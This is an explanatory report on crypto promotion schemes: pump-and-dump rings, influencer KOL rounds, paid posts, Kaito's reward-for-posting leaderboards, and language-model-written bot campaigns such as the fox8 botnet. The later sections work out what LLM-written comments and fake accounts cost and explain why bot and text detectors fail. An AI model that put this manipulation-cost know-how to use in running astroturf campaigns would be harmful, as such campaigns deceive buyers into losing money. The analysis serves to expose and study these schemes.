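For each burst, the researchers looked at minute-by-minute trading for 90 minutes before and after the day's first message about the coin. They found a sudden jump in 302 cases. After they compared the coins with Bitcoin and dollar-pegged tokens to remove market-wide movements, 120 cases remained. They classified 47 of these as pump-and-dumps because the price soon lost more than 70% of its gain or trading fell below 30% of its peak. In the other 73, the rise largely lasted.

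About 0.5% of the bursts passed every test for a suspected pump-and-dump. The tests would exclude a shilling campaign that failed to move the price or raised it slowly over several days, so this figure doesn't estimate how much crypto talk on Telegram is manipulative. The classification also depends on the limits the researchers chose, and 18 of the 120 cases changed category when they tried other reasonable values.

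Moura and colleagues compared messages about suspected pumps with messages about lasting price rises and found no significant difference in any of six features of language, including certainty, positive emotion and talk of rewards. But the suspected pumps drew about 930 messages each, compared with about 100 for the lasting rises. Their messages also came earlier, with the median message 4.3 minutes before the price peaked, compared with 14.5 minutes after the peak for lasting rises.

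The researchers read this as a sign that promotion drives pumps, while ordinary discussion follows price rises. That is plausible, but the average pump took 14.6 minutes to peak, so the price was probably already rising when a message appeared 4.3 minutes before the peak. Some of these messages may only have reported the rise. One message from a suspected pump, reproduced in the study, reads like an automated alert that the coin Ravencoin had risen 14.81%. Moura and colleagues themselves describe their evidence as correlational.

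### PumpCell

Solidus Labs' *Crypto Pump-and-Dump* describes PumpCell, a Telegram ring that ran pump-and-dump schemes on Solana and BNB Smart Chain. According to CoinDesk's *Telegram Ring Ran Pump-and-Dump Network That Netted $800K in a Month* (2025), the group was invite-only and had been active since at least late 2024. Solidus estimated that the group made $800,000 in October 2025.

Members created a token or picked a new one, then used software to buy it within seconds of its launch. The price spike set off automated alerts, which drew in people who copy other traders' purchases. Members then promoted the token with memes and invented stories, sometimes impersonating real projects, and sold near the peak. One token, ZERO, reached a nominal value of almost $2 million in under an hour.

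Solidus's head of investigations, Spyridon Antonopoulos, told CoinDesk that the group had a few dozen users and promoted a few dozen tokens that month. If that means 30 to 50 tokens, the average profit was roughly $16,000 to $27,000 per token. Big Pump Signal needed a huge membership to move prices on established exchanges, but a few dozen people with fast software can move the price of a new token with almost no money behind it. Much of the audience then comes from alerts and copy traders.

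The profit figure is an estimate that depends on whether Solidus identified the right wallets. Solidus sells market-surveillance software, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks large. It calls PumpCell a template for modern schemes rather than an exception, but one case isn't enough to tell how many similar groups exist.

### What public channels leave out

PumpCell's planning would not have appeared in the public channels that Moura and colleagues studied. Their sample also left out public discussion groups on Telegram, private messages and payments. If 50 channels praise a coin on the same afternoon, the public record may look the same whether one person paid them all or each channel copied the one before it.

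Deletions also leave gaps in the data. Cernera and colleagues could get full details directly from Telegram for only 52.8% of operations, often because administrators had removed the token's address. They recovered most of the rest from blockchain records. A researcher using only the messages would have lost nearly half the sample, disproportionately from channels that routinely delete evidence.

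### Why real fans can look like bots

Bot detection relies on visible signs such as posting rate and profile details. F-Secure's *The anatomy of a crypto pump and dump scam on X* examines an account that posted 250 times in less than 12 hours, or about once every three minutes, to promote a Telegram pump channel. That pace is strong evidence of automation. F-Secure also pointed to the account's empty profile, lack of followers, NFT-style picture and username containing a long number. These are much weaker evidence, since a real person's new account could have all of them. When F-Secure asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the account was a bot, it answered yes with 96% confidence. That answer adds little, because a chatbot's stated confidence isn't a measured error rate.

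Even an accurate detector can mislabel many people when most of the accounts it checks are real. Suppose that 10,000 accounts discuss a token and 1,000 of them are bots. A detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the people will flag 900 bots and 450 people. A third of the accounts it flags will then belong to real users. (The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever bots are a minority.)

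Synchronised timing can also be misleading. Fans post at the same moment because they have all seen the same exchange listing, celebrity post or price alert. Members of an honest raid post together because someone openly asked them to. A detector would correctly flag the raid members as coordinated, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they are bots or are hiding anything.

In trading data, too, a rush to buy looks much the same whether people are following a secret signal or a popular thread. La Morgia and colleagues built a program that could recognise a pump within 25 seconds by detecting a rush of orders to buy immediately at any price. After some tuning, it could also detect what they call "crowd pumps", in which Reddit users openly urged one another to buy the coins Dogecoin and XRP in early 2021.

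*Attentional DoS* (2026), a study of reposting on X, notes that some newer detection methods treat coordination as a matter of degree. This suits fan communities better than a yes-or-no label, because friends who share jokes in a group chat and repost one another are somewhat coordinated even if nobody directs them. But a high score wouldn't show whether they had hidden anything.

To show that hype is coordinated, an investigator needs evidence about the people behind the accounts, such as a payment from the token's creator or a message telling raiders to hide their holdings. Some public patterns are also stronger evidence than simultaneous posting alone. Fifty accounts that praise a token a minute after a celebrity mentions it may just belong to fans who get notifications of the celebrity's posts, but if they praise it a minute before it exists, someone must have told them it was coming.

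## Influencer rounds, paid posts and rewards for posting

Promoters can pay real people to praise a token. They can sell influencers cheap tokens before the public can buy, pay for a single post, or reward anyone who posts enough about a project. Most of the people posting are real, so the promotion doesn't inflate the number of people talking. But a buyer weighing their praise still needs to know whether they mean it, whether someone paid them, and whether they disclose the payment.

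### The terms of a KOL round

A KOL round is a private sale of tokens to influencers, also called key opinion leaders (KOLs), on favourable terms, with promotion expected or hoped for in return. Start-ups usually raise money by selling shares to venture capital funds, which may wait years for a chance to sell them. A crypto start-up can sell tokens instead of shares, or both, and early investors can often sell the tokens within months.

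The discount is how much less the influencer pays than other investors. The unlocking schedule, or vesting, sets when the influencer may sell. Part of the allocation typically unlocks on the launch date, when public trading begins, and the rest unlocks over the following months. In return, the influencer may be obliged to promote the token, either by a written contract or by an unwritten understanding.

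For the Bloomberg investigation *KOL Round Financing*, Weeks, Shen and Miller (2024) interviewed people on several sides of these deals. Simon Chadwick, co-founder of the token-launch company Eclipse Fi, told them that influencers could get discounts of 20% to 50% and could sell sooner than other investors. Eclipse Fi had a network of more than 400 influencer investors. An account with 5,000 followers could qualify if its owner wrote research threads, and some members had invested in hundreds of rounds. Others used fake accounts to buy into the same round several times, so projects that were trying to buy an audience sometimes got a sock puppet instead.

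Nobody knows how common KOL rounds are. Dealroom, a company that tracks start-up funding, told Bloomberg that the details are hard to get, so firms like it don't report these deals separately.

### Monad's round

The best-known case involves Monad Labs, which raised $225 million in 2024 to build a blockchain that would compete with Ethereum and Solana. The venture capital firm Paradigm led the round (Schwartz, 2024, *Paradigm leads $225 million round for Monad Labs*), at a valuation of $3 billion. According to Bloomberg's sources, some influencers could invest at a valuation capped at $600 million, one-fifth as much. If the terms were otherwise the same, $10,000 from an influencer bought a stake that would have cost Paradigm $50,000.

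Bloomberg did not report any explicit requirement for investors to promote Monad, and one investor said the company had made no such demand. The reporters found no indication that the round had broken US securities law. Monad's chief executive, Keone Hon, declined to discuss the unlocking schedule or any disclosure rules.

There is little public testimony about this round. Joshua Cheong, an engineer at another crypto company, first told the reporters that he had invested as a KOL and that Monad hadn't required him to promote it. After the article appeared, he checked his documents and found that he hadn't taken part in the round.

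Monad confirmed the names of some individual investors. The Block's *Monad Labs raises $225 million in funding round led by Paradigm* lists several well-known crypto accounts among them, including Ansem, Hsaka and Inversebrah. The list doesn't give the price each paid, so it doesn't show who got the discount. Readers of the article could learn that Ansem had invested in Monad, but someone who saw only a post praising the project would have relied on its author to mention the investment.

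### Written and unwritten duties

Other projects put influencers' obligations in writing. Weeks and colleagues saw one contract that required influencers who invested at a discount to promote the project in long podcasts and TikTok videos, and to disclose their connection to it whenever they promoted it.

Jed Breed, a venture investor, told Bloomberg that large projects don't usually make an influencer's allocation conditional on particular tasks. Breed had never seen such a deal, and thought that the projects wanted a "whisper network" among influencers. An unwritten expectation can still be effective, because influencers who hope to get into the next round have a reason to promote the current project, and the allocation they already hold gains value when they do.

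Oddly, the contract with the explicit duty treated readers better in one respect, because the same document obliged influencers to be open. Where nobody writes anything down, disclosure is easily left to the influencer. The pseudonymous consultant 0xJeff, whose firm offers "KOL management", told Bloomberg that it depended on whether the influencer wanted the community to know. (US regulators see it differently, as a later section explains.)

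Not every KOL round comes with a large discount. Humanity Protocol, an identity-checking project, raised about $1.5 million from influencers in March 2024 and limited each of them to $25,000, so at least 60 must have taken part. Its founder, Terence Kwok, said the influencers got terms similar to those of some venture firms. If so, their main benefit was access to a sale that was closed to the public, which is still worth something if the token later launches at a higher price.

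### How an influencer can recover the whole stake on launch day

In a hypothetical example, an influencer pays $10,000 for 500,000 tokens, at $0.02 each. The token launches at $0.10, and 20% of the influencer's tokens unlock that day. The influencer sells those 100,000 tokens for $10,000, recovering the whole investment. Any money from selling the remaining 400,000 tokens is profit.

A follower who spends $10,000 at launch gets 100,000 tokens, possibly the ones the influencer is selling. If the price then falls by 90%, to $0.01, the follower's tokens are worth $1,000. The influencer has $10,000 from the first sale, plus remaining tokens worth $4,000 once they unlock, for an overall gain of 40%.

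The calculation depends on three numbers:

share of stake recovered at launch = share unlocked × launch price ÷ price paid.

With 20% of the tokens unlocked, the influencer recovers the full investment in the first sale only if the launch price is at least five times the price they paid. The table keeps the launch price at $0.10 and the unlock at 20%, and changes only the price the influencer paid.

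| Price the influencer paid | Share of stake recovered on launch day | How far the price can then fall before the influencer loses money |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 100% | All the way to zero |
| $0.05 | 40% | 62.5% |
| $0.08 | 25% | 25% |
| $0.10, the same as the public | 20% | Not at all |

The 20% to 50% discounts Chadwick described match the two middle rows only if the token launches at the price other private investors paid. If it launches at several times that price, as private investors hope, even an influencer with a modest discount can be near the top row.

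The example also assumes that the influencer can sell 100,000 tokens without lowering the price. In a thin market that won't be true, especially if 60 influencers have tokens unlocking on the same day. Those who sell first will get better prices, so they all have a reason to sell quickly.

### Does a stake show conviction?

Defenders of KOL rounds can argue that an influencer with a stake has put money behind an opinion. The argument has some merit, because before launch the influencer can lose the whole stake if the project fails, and 0xJeff told Bloomberg that many of these rounds were going badly. Buying a project's tokens is therefore better evidence of belief in it than charging to post about them.

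But on the terms in the example, the argument no longer holds from launch day, when the public can first act on the recommendation. An influencer who sells the unlocked tokens has no money left at risk, yet followers who hear "I'm invested in this" may assume the influencer will lose money alongside them if it goes wrong.

An influencer may buy out of conviction that the product is good, or that the token will open well above the private price. Someone with a large following has particular reason to expect a strong opening, since their own posts will help produce it. If an influencer has stakes in hundreds of projects, a single stake isn't much evidence of either belief, because a few successes can cover the losses on all the failures.

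The defence is stronger when the influencer pays what other investors pay, can't sell for a long time, and tells followers about both. In practice, these terms can conflict. Chadwick said that in large venture-backed deals, influencers often accept longer vesting but ask for a bigger discount. The discount offsets some of the added risk of waiting longer to sell.

Some promoters do believe in what they promote. Glauber Contessoto, a Dogecoin enthusiast, kept his coins through a crash that wiped out most of their value. He had said beforehand that selling would feel like letting everybody down. Holding through such a loss is much better evidence of sincerity than owning an allocation, but followers who did the same also lost money.

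People in the industry are divided about these rounds. CL, a pseudonymous influencer with nearly 200,000 followers, told Bloomberg that they constantly received offers and turned them down to protect their reputation. CL saw the trend as pump-and-dump on a larger scale. Emily Meyers, Electric Capital's chief legal officer, said she would advise projects against KOL rounds because of the legal risk. The firm had itself invested in Monad's round.

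### Single paid posts

Buying a single post is simpler. The project and the influencer agree a price, and the influencer needn't own the token or care what happens to it afterwards. An interviewee in VICE's *Buying Authenticity*, which examined earlier leaked lists of paid promoters, said that projects need people to "buy authenticity from". He thought customers distrust advertisements and look for advice from influencers they already trust. A clear label would show customers that the post is an advertisement, so both sides have a reason to leave it off.

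On 1 September 2025 the investigator ZachXBT published a price sheet from one promotional campaign, with the names and wallet addresses of more than 200 influencers. According to ForkLog (2025), he wrote that more than 160 accounts had accepted the deal and that he had seen fewer than five disclose the posts as advertising. Prices ran from $50 to $60,000 a post, according to blocmates' *200+ Influencers Named in Paid Crypto Promotion Leak, Few Disclosed Ads* (2025). The same article changed "fewer than five accounts" to "less than 5%", which is a different claim, since four accounts out of 160 would be 2.5%.

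The payments are the strongest part of this evidence because anyone can check that money reached a particular wallet. MEXC reported that when people doubted the $60,000 figure, ZachXBT posted the blockchain record of the transfer. The sheet is still needed to connect the transfer with a post.

ZachXBT pointed out that the sheet came from a single project and that he hadn't compiled it. It lists people already picked out as likely to accept money, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all crypto influencers hide payments. He may also have missed disclosures that influencers put in a reply or added later, and some who accepted the deal may never have posted. But the gap is too large for a few errors to close. If 160 influencers posted and he overlooked as many as 50 disclosures, about two-thirds of the accounts would still have disclosed nothing.

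The influencers on the sheet were apparently real account owners, and they had agreed to take money, but the price list doesn't show whether they were sincere. Some may have liked the token and would perhaps have promoted it without pay. ZachXBT has said that he sees nothing wrong with paid promotion when the influencer believes in the project, and his main complaint was the missing disclosure. Even a sincere influencer who hides the payment is shilling, because followers can't take the payment into account.

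### What happened to prices after influencers' tweets

Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Crypto-influencers*, measured how well influencers' recommendations turned out. They studied about 36,000 tweets by 180 of the most prominent crypto influencers, covering more than 1,600 crypto assets over the two years to December 2022. They found the influencers through published lists and took daily prices from the data site CoinGecko. Each observation was one influencer's mention of one coin on one day, according to an announcement by Indiana University's Kelley School of Business.

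Prices rose at first and then fell. The figures up to 30 days come from the announcement, and the 90-day figure comes from a ProMarket article by one of the researchers, *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023).

| Period | Average return |
|---|---|
| One day | +1.83% |
| Two days | +1.57% |
| From day two to day five | −1.02% |
| Cumulative, ending after 10 days | −2.24% |
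| Cumulative, ending after 30 days | −6.53% |
| Cumulative, ending after 90 days | −18.90% |

Smaller coins did worse. The researchers estimated that someone who bought a small, little-known token on the day of the tweet and held it for 30 days would have lost 7.9%, turning $1,000 into $921. Someone who repeated this every month for a year would have lost almost 63%. The pattern was also stronger for enthusiastic tweets and for recommendations to buy.

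About 58% of the influencers described themselves as financial professionals or experts. The coins they tweeted about did worse afterwards than those mentioned by other influencers, and coins mentioned by self-described experts with many followers did even worse.

The early rise was too small and brief to help followers much. Mark Piorkowski, one of the researchers, noted that a follower could profit only by selling very soon after the tweet, which often isn't practical. These tweets predate pump.fun, but buying and selling there now costs about 2.5% in fees, more than the average first-day gain.

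Ken Merkley called the pattern consistent with pump-and-dump schemes, but claimed only that the advice had little long-term value. The researchers also offered more innocent explanations. Influencers may sincerely believe crypto prices only go up, or may promote whatever is popular to gain followers. Someone who keeps recommending coins just after they become fashionable will often do so near a price peak, without taking money from anyone.

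The first-day rise doesn't prove payment either, because an unpaid tweet can also attract buyers. When a coin rises on the same day that an influencer mentions it, daily prices can't show which came first, so the influencer may sometimes have been reacting to the rise. To identify paid tweets, researchers would need something like the leaked price sheet, with payments they could match to particular posts.

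### How Kaito paid people to post

Reward-for-posting schemes extended paid promotion from a few hundred influencers to anyone with an X account. The crypto industry calls them InfoFi, short for "information finance". The largest was Yaps, run by Kaito, a company that also sells data about what the crypto world is discussing. According to Blockworks' *Is InfoFi an investable sector?*, a project put up a pot of tokens, users registered with Kaito and posted about the project on X, and each user's share depended on Kaito's scores. The exchange dYdX, for example, committed $50,000 a month in tokens. By the time Blockworks wrote, Kaito had helped distribute $72.3 million to its users, not counting a giveaway of its own token.

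According to Lombard's *Kaito Yappers*, a guide from one participating project, Kaito scored users on how many relevant posts they wrote, how much response the posts drew, and how original and in-depth they were. Responses from accounts with good reputations counted for more, and posts that drew too little response might earn nothing. Lumiterra, a project with its own leaderboard, told users that a language model judged whether their posts were insightful and original, and that spamming buzzwords wouldn't work. Public leaderboards ranked users daily.

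In the simplest version of such a scheme, a user's reward is

pot × own points ÷ everyone's points.

A user with 1% of the points in a pot the size of dYdX's would get $500 a month, but most could expect far less. BlockEden.xyz's *Kaito After YAPS* (2026) describes a weekly prize of $5,000 in Kaito's own token, split among the top 50 users and 50 up-and-coming ones. That averages $50 each for 100 people in a community of 157,000.

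When a project divides a fixed pot of money among users based on how much they post, each user has a reason to post more than the others to get a larger share. The project gets more and more posts for the same total payout.

### Why the scheme drew generated replies

Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, had tried to reward quality rather than volume, and the filters probably stopped the crudest spam. But the scoring rules gave users a reason to reply to famous accounts. A guide on ChainCatcher explained that points depended heavily on reactions from an "Inner Circle" of influential accounts, and advised users to comment on those accounts' posts with data or insight. That is reasonable advice for one person, but if thousands of people follow it, the influential accounts get thousands of replies from strangers hoping for points.

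Thoughtful replies take time to write, and the expected reward was small. A chatbot removes most of that work and produces fluent, on-topic text that is worded differently each time. These are roughly the qualities that an automated judge of originality can check. Checking whether the poster believes the reply, or has even read it, is much harder.

Four Pillars' *Moneyballing InfoFi* presents Yaps as an attempt to reward thoughtful posts in a community where big influencers usually dominate. That aim was sensible, but it became harder to achieve once money depended on the score, because users studied the scoring and wrote posts to score well.

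### X's ban

On 15 January 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting on it. Bier blamed these apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *X's API Policy Shift Causes KAITO Token to Plummet* (2026). X cut off the apps' access to its API, the interface other companies' software uses to read and write posts.

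Bier had an interest in blaming outsiders for the state of X, but Hu largely agreed about the spam. Hu wrote that Kaito had spent a year trying tighter eligibility, higher thresholds and different incentives, but that low-quality posts and spam had "largely remained" across the crypto world, according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). Hu partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and competitors with weaker filters or none.

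X already had a rule against these schemes when Bier presented the ban as a policy change. X's *Developer Policy* forbids developers from paying people, in money or virtual currency, for posts, replies, likes or reposts. X's *Platform usage guidelines* contained the same rule by September 2025, while Yaps was still running. X seems to have tolerated the schemes until they produced too much spam.

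Kaito closed Yaps and its paid leaderboards the same day. Its token was down 14.5% when The Block reported the news. Unchained reported that Xeet, a similar service, also halted its campaigns. Cookie shut its similar Snaps programme after talks with X but remained a paying customer for X's data, according to BeInCrypto.

Some users thought X was inconsistent, since it also pays creators based on engagement from premium users. CoinCentral's *X Bans Reward-Based Posting As Users Welcome Cleanup Of Reply Spam* quotes one marketer who expected people to keep publishing slop as long as they could make money from it. This is a fair objection if the aim is to reduce spam. But X's payments don't depend on mentioning a particular token. A Kaito campaign used money from a project's backers to pay users to talk about that project, so it could also distort what people seemed to think of it.

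### What replaced the schemes

Kaito first replaced open rewards with Kaito Studio, which matches brands with selected creators on X, YouTube and TikTok. Hu wrote that a "permissionless" model, in which anyone could join, was no longer viable. Studio is closer to an ordinary influencer agency. Selecting creators should reduce spam, but readers still need to know whether each creator discloses the payment.

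Kaito's other new product, launched in March 2026 with the betting site Polymarket, is a set of markets where users bet on how much attention a subject will receive. One early market, about attention to Polymarket itself, attracted more than $1.3 million in bets, according to BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to crypto companies and is enthusiastic about the idea. Someone who has bet that attention to a token will rise has a reason to post about it, or to pay others to, though BlockEden.xyz argues that platforms will tolerate these markets because nobody gets paid to post.

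Noise, another company building a market in attention, said the ban hadn't affected it. The day before, it had announced a $7.1 million funding round led by Paradigm, according to Cryptoast's *La plateforme X vient-elle de tuer le secteur de l'InfoFi ?*

Kaito hasn't entirely dropped paying for posts from its plans. Blockworks' *KAITO Token Transparency Filing*, from the second half of 2026, lists creator incentives among the company's priorities, along with its data service and Kaito Connect, a product that directs attention and rewards among creators, users and brands. Kaito has also confirmed a new data agreement with X, according to a brief Russian-language item, MirTesen's *KAITO взлетел на 45% за неделю*, but that doesn't by itself mean X has allowed paid posting again.

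Most people in these schemes were presumably real, though chatbots wrote some of their posts. Their sincerity is hard to judge even in principle. Kaito didn't supply opinions for users to repeat, but someone who hopes to receive a project's tokens has little reason to criticize the project. Anyone could look at a leaderboard, but a reader who came across a single admiring reply couldn't easily tell that its author was collecting points.

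### Paid stunts on pump.fun

On 4 June 2026 pump.fun opened a marketplace called GO, where users offer cryptocurrency to anyone who completes a task. Its slogan was "Pay ANYONE to do ANYTHING", according to The Washington Times (2026). CoinMarketCap's *Pump fun's New Crypto Bounty Feature Under Fire* (2026), citing the New York Post, reported that by 21 June GO had paid out more than $370,000 and had about 270 open offers worth at least another $200,000.

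Crypto projects had paid for small tasks before GO. The Defiant compares GO with services such as Galxe and Zealy, where projects design tasks that introduce users to their products. GO launched with no limits on the kind of task and left the choice to its users and moderators.

Some of the offers were harmless or even kind. One user earned a little over $300 for being the first to prove they had gone to a McDonald's, and another offered about $1,000 to anyone who bailed someone out of jail, according to a CNN report carried by the local station KRDO. But on the first day, someone offered 10,000 SOL, about $690,000 at the time, for a filmed suicide, in a listing that has since been taken down. A man in India had a phrase tattooed on his forehead for another reward.

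Unlike a paid post, a stunt like this doesn't need to include an opinion about a token. The man with the tattoo was real, the offer to pay him was public, and viewers who knew about it had no reason to think he was recommending anything. The stunt still helped promote a token, because memecoins gain buyers from almost any kind of attention. The main objection is that it exploited someone who needed money, and making the offer public doesn't fix that.

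The person who had offered the reward also wanted promotion that CNN's audience would have taken for news. In *It's like a Black Mirror episode*, published in the newsletter tedthoughts, the CNN reporter who covered the story recalls that this person was eager to talk because he hoped CNN would tweet the name of his memecoin and raise its price. He kept asking whether CNN would do so, and the reporter was offered a bribe.

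## What language models make cheaper

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the posts and replies in a promotional campaign for a small fraction of what a person would charge. But an operator who wants to imitate a crowd also needs accounts to post from, and a model can't supply the phone numbers used to register them.

### The parts of a campaign

| Part of the work | What it takes | What a language model changes |
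|---|---|---|
| Writing | Thousands of short comments that don't repeat one another | Cuts the cost sharply |
| Personas | A name, biography, picture and manner for each supposed person | Cuts the cost, with help from image generators |
| Replies in context | Reading a post or chat and answering it sensibly | Replaces slow human work that canned text can't do |
| Translation | Natural wording in each audience's language | Cuts the cost sharply |
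| Accounts and verification | Registered accounts, often with a confirmed phone number | Very little |
| Evading removal | Accounts that survive a platform's checks | Varies the wording, but leaves shared phone numbers and timing as they were |

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before language models, operators had to choose between cheap bots that repeated themselves and couldn't hold a conversation, and people who wrote more convincingly but were slow and expensive. A small team also couldn't easily pose as many different people for months. A language model gives an operator much of the quality of human writing at close to the price of a bot.

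Models can also save much of the work of running the accounts. In autumn 2025, researchers working for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia had a language model write posts for an invented character and an image generator supply matching pictures. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, report that once they had set the system up, it published without further human help on all seven platforms they were testing.

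### Writing 10,000 comments

Model companies charge for the text a model reads and writes, measured in word pieces, which are a little shorter than words on average. (The industry calls these "tokens", but they have nothing to do with crypto.) The cost of a batch of comments is

number of comments × (word pieces read + word pieces written) × price per word piece.

Suppose each comment is 30 word pieces long, or about 20 words, and the model reads 200 word pieces of instructions for each one. Then 10,000 comments use 2.3 million word pieces. If the model must also read 800 word pieces of existing discussion before each reply, the total rises to 10.3 million.

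*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) gives OpenAI's prices as $3 per million word pieces for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and $25 for the larger GPT-4o. These prices are for training the models on extra text rather than for generating text, and newer models have since replaced both, so they only indicate the scale. The total changes in proportion to the price.

Suppose a human worker earns $5 an hour and takes one minute to write a simple comment, or two minutes to read a discussion and reply to it.

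| 10,000 comments | Model at $3 per million | Model at $25 per million | People at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comments | $7 | $58 | $833 |
| Replies in context | $31 | $258 | $1,667 |

The wage is a guess, but piecework prices have been in the same range. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a job in which 2,290 online workers each received 0.10 for creating a YouTube account. The listing gives no currency, but if the payment was in US dollars, 10,000 such tasks would cost $1,000.

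A language model is much cheaper than paying people to write each comment from scratch. But an operator who only wants slogans doesn't need 10,000 original comments. One person could write 50 slogans in an hour for $5, and simple software could repeat them. A model saves almost nothing compared with that, but it gives the operator more varied comments.

Prices for ready-made fake comments also suggest that writing was never a big expense at the bottom of the market. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, researchers found in 2022 that about €10 bought 200 fake comments, or €500 for 10,000. In the 2025 experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for comments under advertisements and received 17,442, or €69 for 10,000. Instagram posts got more than three times the number ordered, while TikTok posts got none. At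 €69 for 10,000, someone typing one comment a minute would earn about 42 euro cents an hour, so software must have posted nearly all of them.

The researchers also traced payments to some of the sellers' crypto wallets. One seller had received 1,307 payments averaging about $95, and another had received 681 averaging about $390. Someone promoting a single token could afford these sums. Commercial bots still mostly amplify crypto scams, advertising and other non-political material, though political content is growing.

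### What the accounts cost

Platforms often text users a code that they must enter to open an account. The code is meant to show that a real person is registering, but sellers offer access to phone numbers that can receive the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms.

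Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.10 for X and $0.89 for Telegram. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that stricter vetting might explain the higher prices for messaging apps, and called X "quite lax". Prices also vary by country. Across all platforms, the average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

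A finished account can cost less than the average verification. In the markets that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked, fake X accounts sold for about 1.3 euro cents each. (They didn't cover Telegram.) Sellers can buy verifications in the cheapest countries, and they can sometimes use one phone number for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models the saving from shared numbers as

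cost per account = price of the number ÷ accounts sharing it + other costs per account.

In older research on Google accounts, a phone number cost at least 14 cents, and an email address and a solved "are you human?" puzzle together cost another 0.57 cents. An account with its own number therefore cost about 14.6 cents, while five accounts sharing one number cost about 3.4 cents each. Sharing a number is riskier for the operator, because a platform that discovers one of the five accounts can use the number to find the other four.

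The cost of accounts depends mostly on how many comments the operator posts from each one. The table shows how much it would cost to post 10,000 comments.

| Comments per account | Accounts needed | Verification for X | Ready-made X accounts | Verification for Telegram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $1,000 | €130 | $8,900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $100 | €13 | $890 |
| 100 | 100 | $10 | €1.30 | $89 |

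In the middle row, which assumes simple comments and the higher model price, replacing human writers with a model lowers the combined cost of writing and verification on X from about $930 to $160, or by 83%. On Telegram, the cost falls from about $1,720 to $950, or by 45%, and nearly all of the remainder is the cost of accounts. These figures are minimums because some verification attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another.

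### Removal usually comes too late

Five weeks after the 2025 purchases, X had removed 82% of the fake accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had identified. An operator who wanted 1,000 such accounts to last that long would need to start with about 5,600. The average removal rate across platforms was 50%, up from 13% the year before.

That is a real improvement, but five weeks is a long time for a memecoin. The staged token America250 reached trending lists in under five hours, and the accounts that ZachXBT investigated promoted ORAMAMA for a single day. If a fake account lasts until its owner has sold their tokens, removing it afterwards doesn't help the buyers, but it does make the next campaign harder, especially for an operator who has spent months building an audience.

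The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts on X, and the platform removed only 2.5% of them within five days.

### How refusals exposed fox8

The best-documented case of generated crypto promotion dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it by searching Twitter for ChatGPT refusals that careless operators had posted without checking. These were often recognizable because ChatGPT described itself as an AI language model when it refused a request.

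The researchers searched for that self-description in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found it in 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, about 76 seemed to belong to humans who were quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three supposed news sites, including one called fox8. The researchers picked out every account that linked to any of the three sites, 1,140 in all, and named them the fox8 botnet.

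The three sites looked suspicious. They were all registered within two days in February 2023, shared an internet address, copied their articles from established outlets and urged visitors to install dubious software. But only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to them. Most of the bots' top hashtags, and most of the outside accounts they promoted, were about cryptocurrency and blockchains. Yang and Menczer didn't identify the operator or measure whether the promotion moved any token's price.

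Individually, the accounts looked fairly ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, and they had an average of 74 followers. Many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Their activity was a plausible mix of 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% reposts.

The fox8 bots were connected to each other in unusual ways. On average, about 14 other accounts in the network followed each bot, and most bots had close to that number. Among ordinary users, a few people have many followers and most have few. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to be linked by a reply as two other accounts that had posted the same ChatGPT phrase.

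Yang and Menczer found 1,205 tweets whose text revealed that a language model had written them. About 81% were refusals to write harmful or abusive text, and another 12% came from requests that the model couldn't carry out, such as looking at a particular tweet. A few were refusals to give investment advice or predict prices. These percentages don't show what the network usually posted, because a request for a cheerful comment about a token would rarely produce a refusal.

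### Where the detectors failed

The researchers first tried Botometer, the bot-scoring program that Nizzoli and colleagues had used on crypto accounts in 2019. It detected almost none of the fox8 bots. Its designers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and it scored each account separately, but these accounts looked most human when viewed individually.

The researchers then tried two detectors of machine-written text. GPTZero gave almost every tweet a score near zero, even those in which ChatGPT had identified itself. OpenAI's detector did better when they averaged its scores across each account's tweets. On a test set of 1,140 bots and 1,140 people, the bots scored higher on average, and a suitable cut-off separated the two groups fairly well.

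But the method was unreliable outside the test set. With the same cut-off, it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. The researchers checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the 250 belonged to people who had written one or two very short tweets. The detector gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen", and crypto comments are often just as short.

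Looking at the accounts together worked much better, because their shared links and mutual follows revealed the network. But this didn't test an automatic detector. The researchers already had a clue that led them to the network, and they didn't measure how many unknown networks the same patterns would catch or how many fan groups they would wrongly flag.

### Careless operators are easier to find

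The search could find only accounts that had posted or shared the giveaway phrase, and all 1,140 bots were among the original 9,112 accounts. The study would therefore miss any other accounts run by the same operator that never posted or shared the phrase, as well as every network whose operator read the output before posting it.

Suppose that 100 operators run similar networks and 95 of them delete refusals. The search can then find at most five networks, and they will be the worst managed. A researcher who studied those five might conclude that generated promotion is clumsy, when the search found them only because they were clumsy. Yang and Menczer recognised this problem and thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but researchers can't estimate the number of careful operators from a sample of careless ones.

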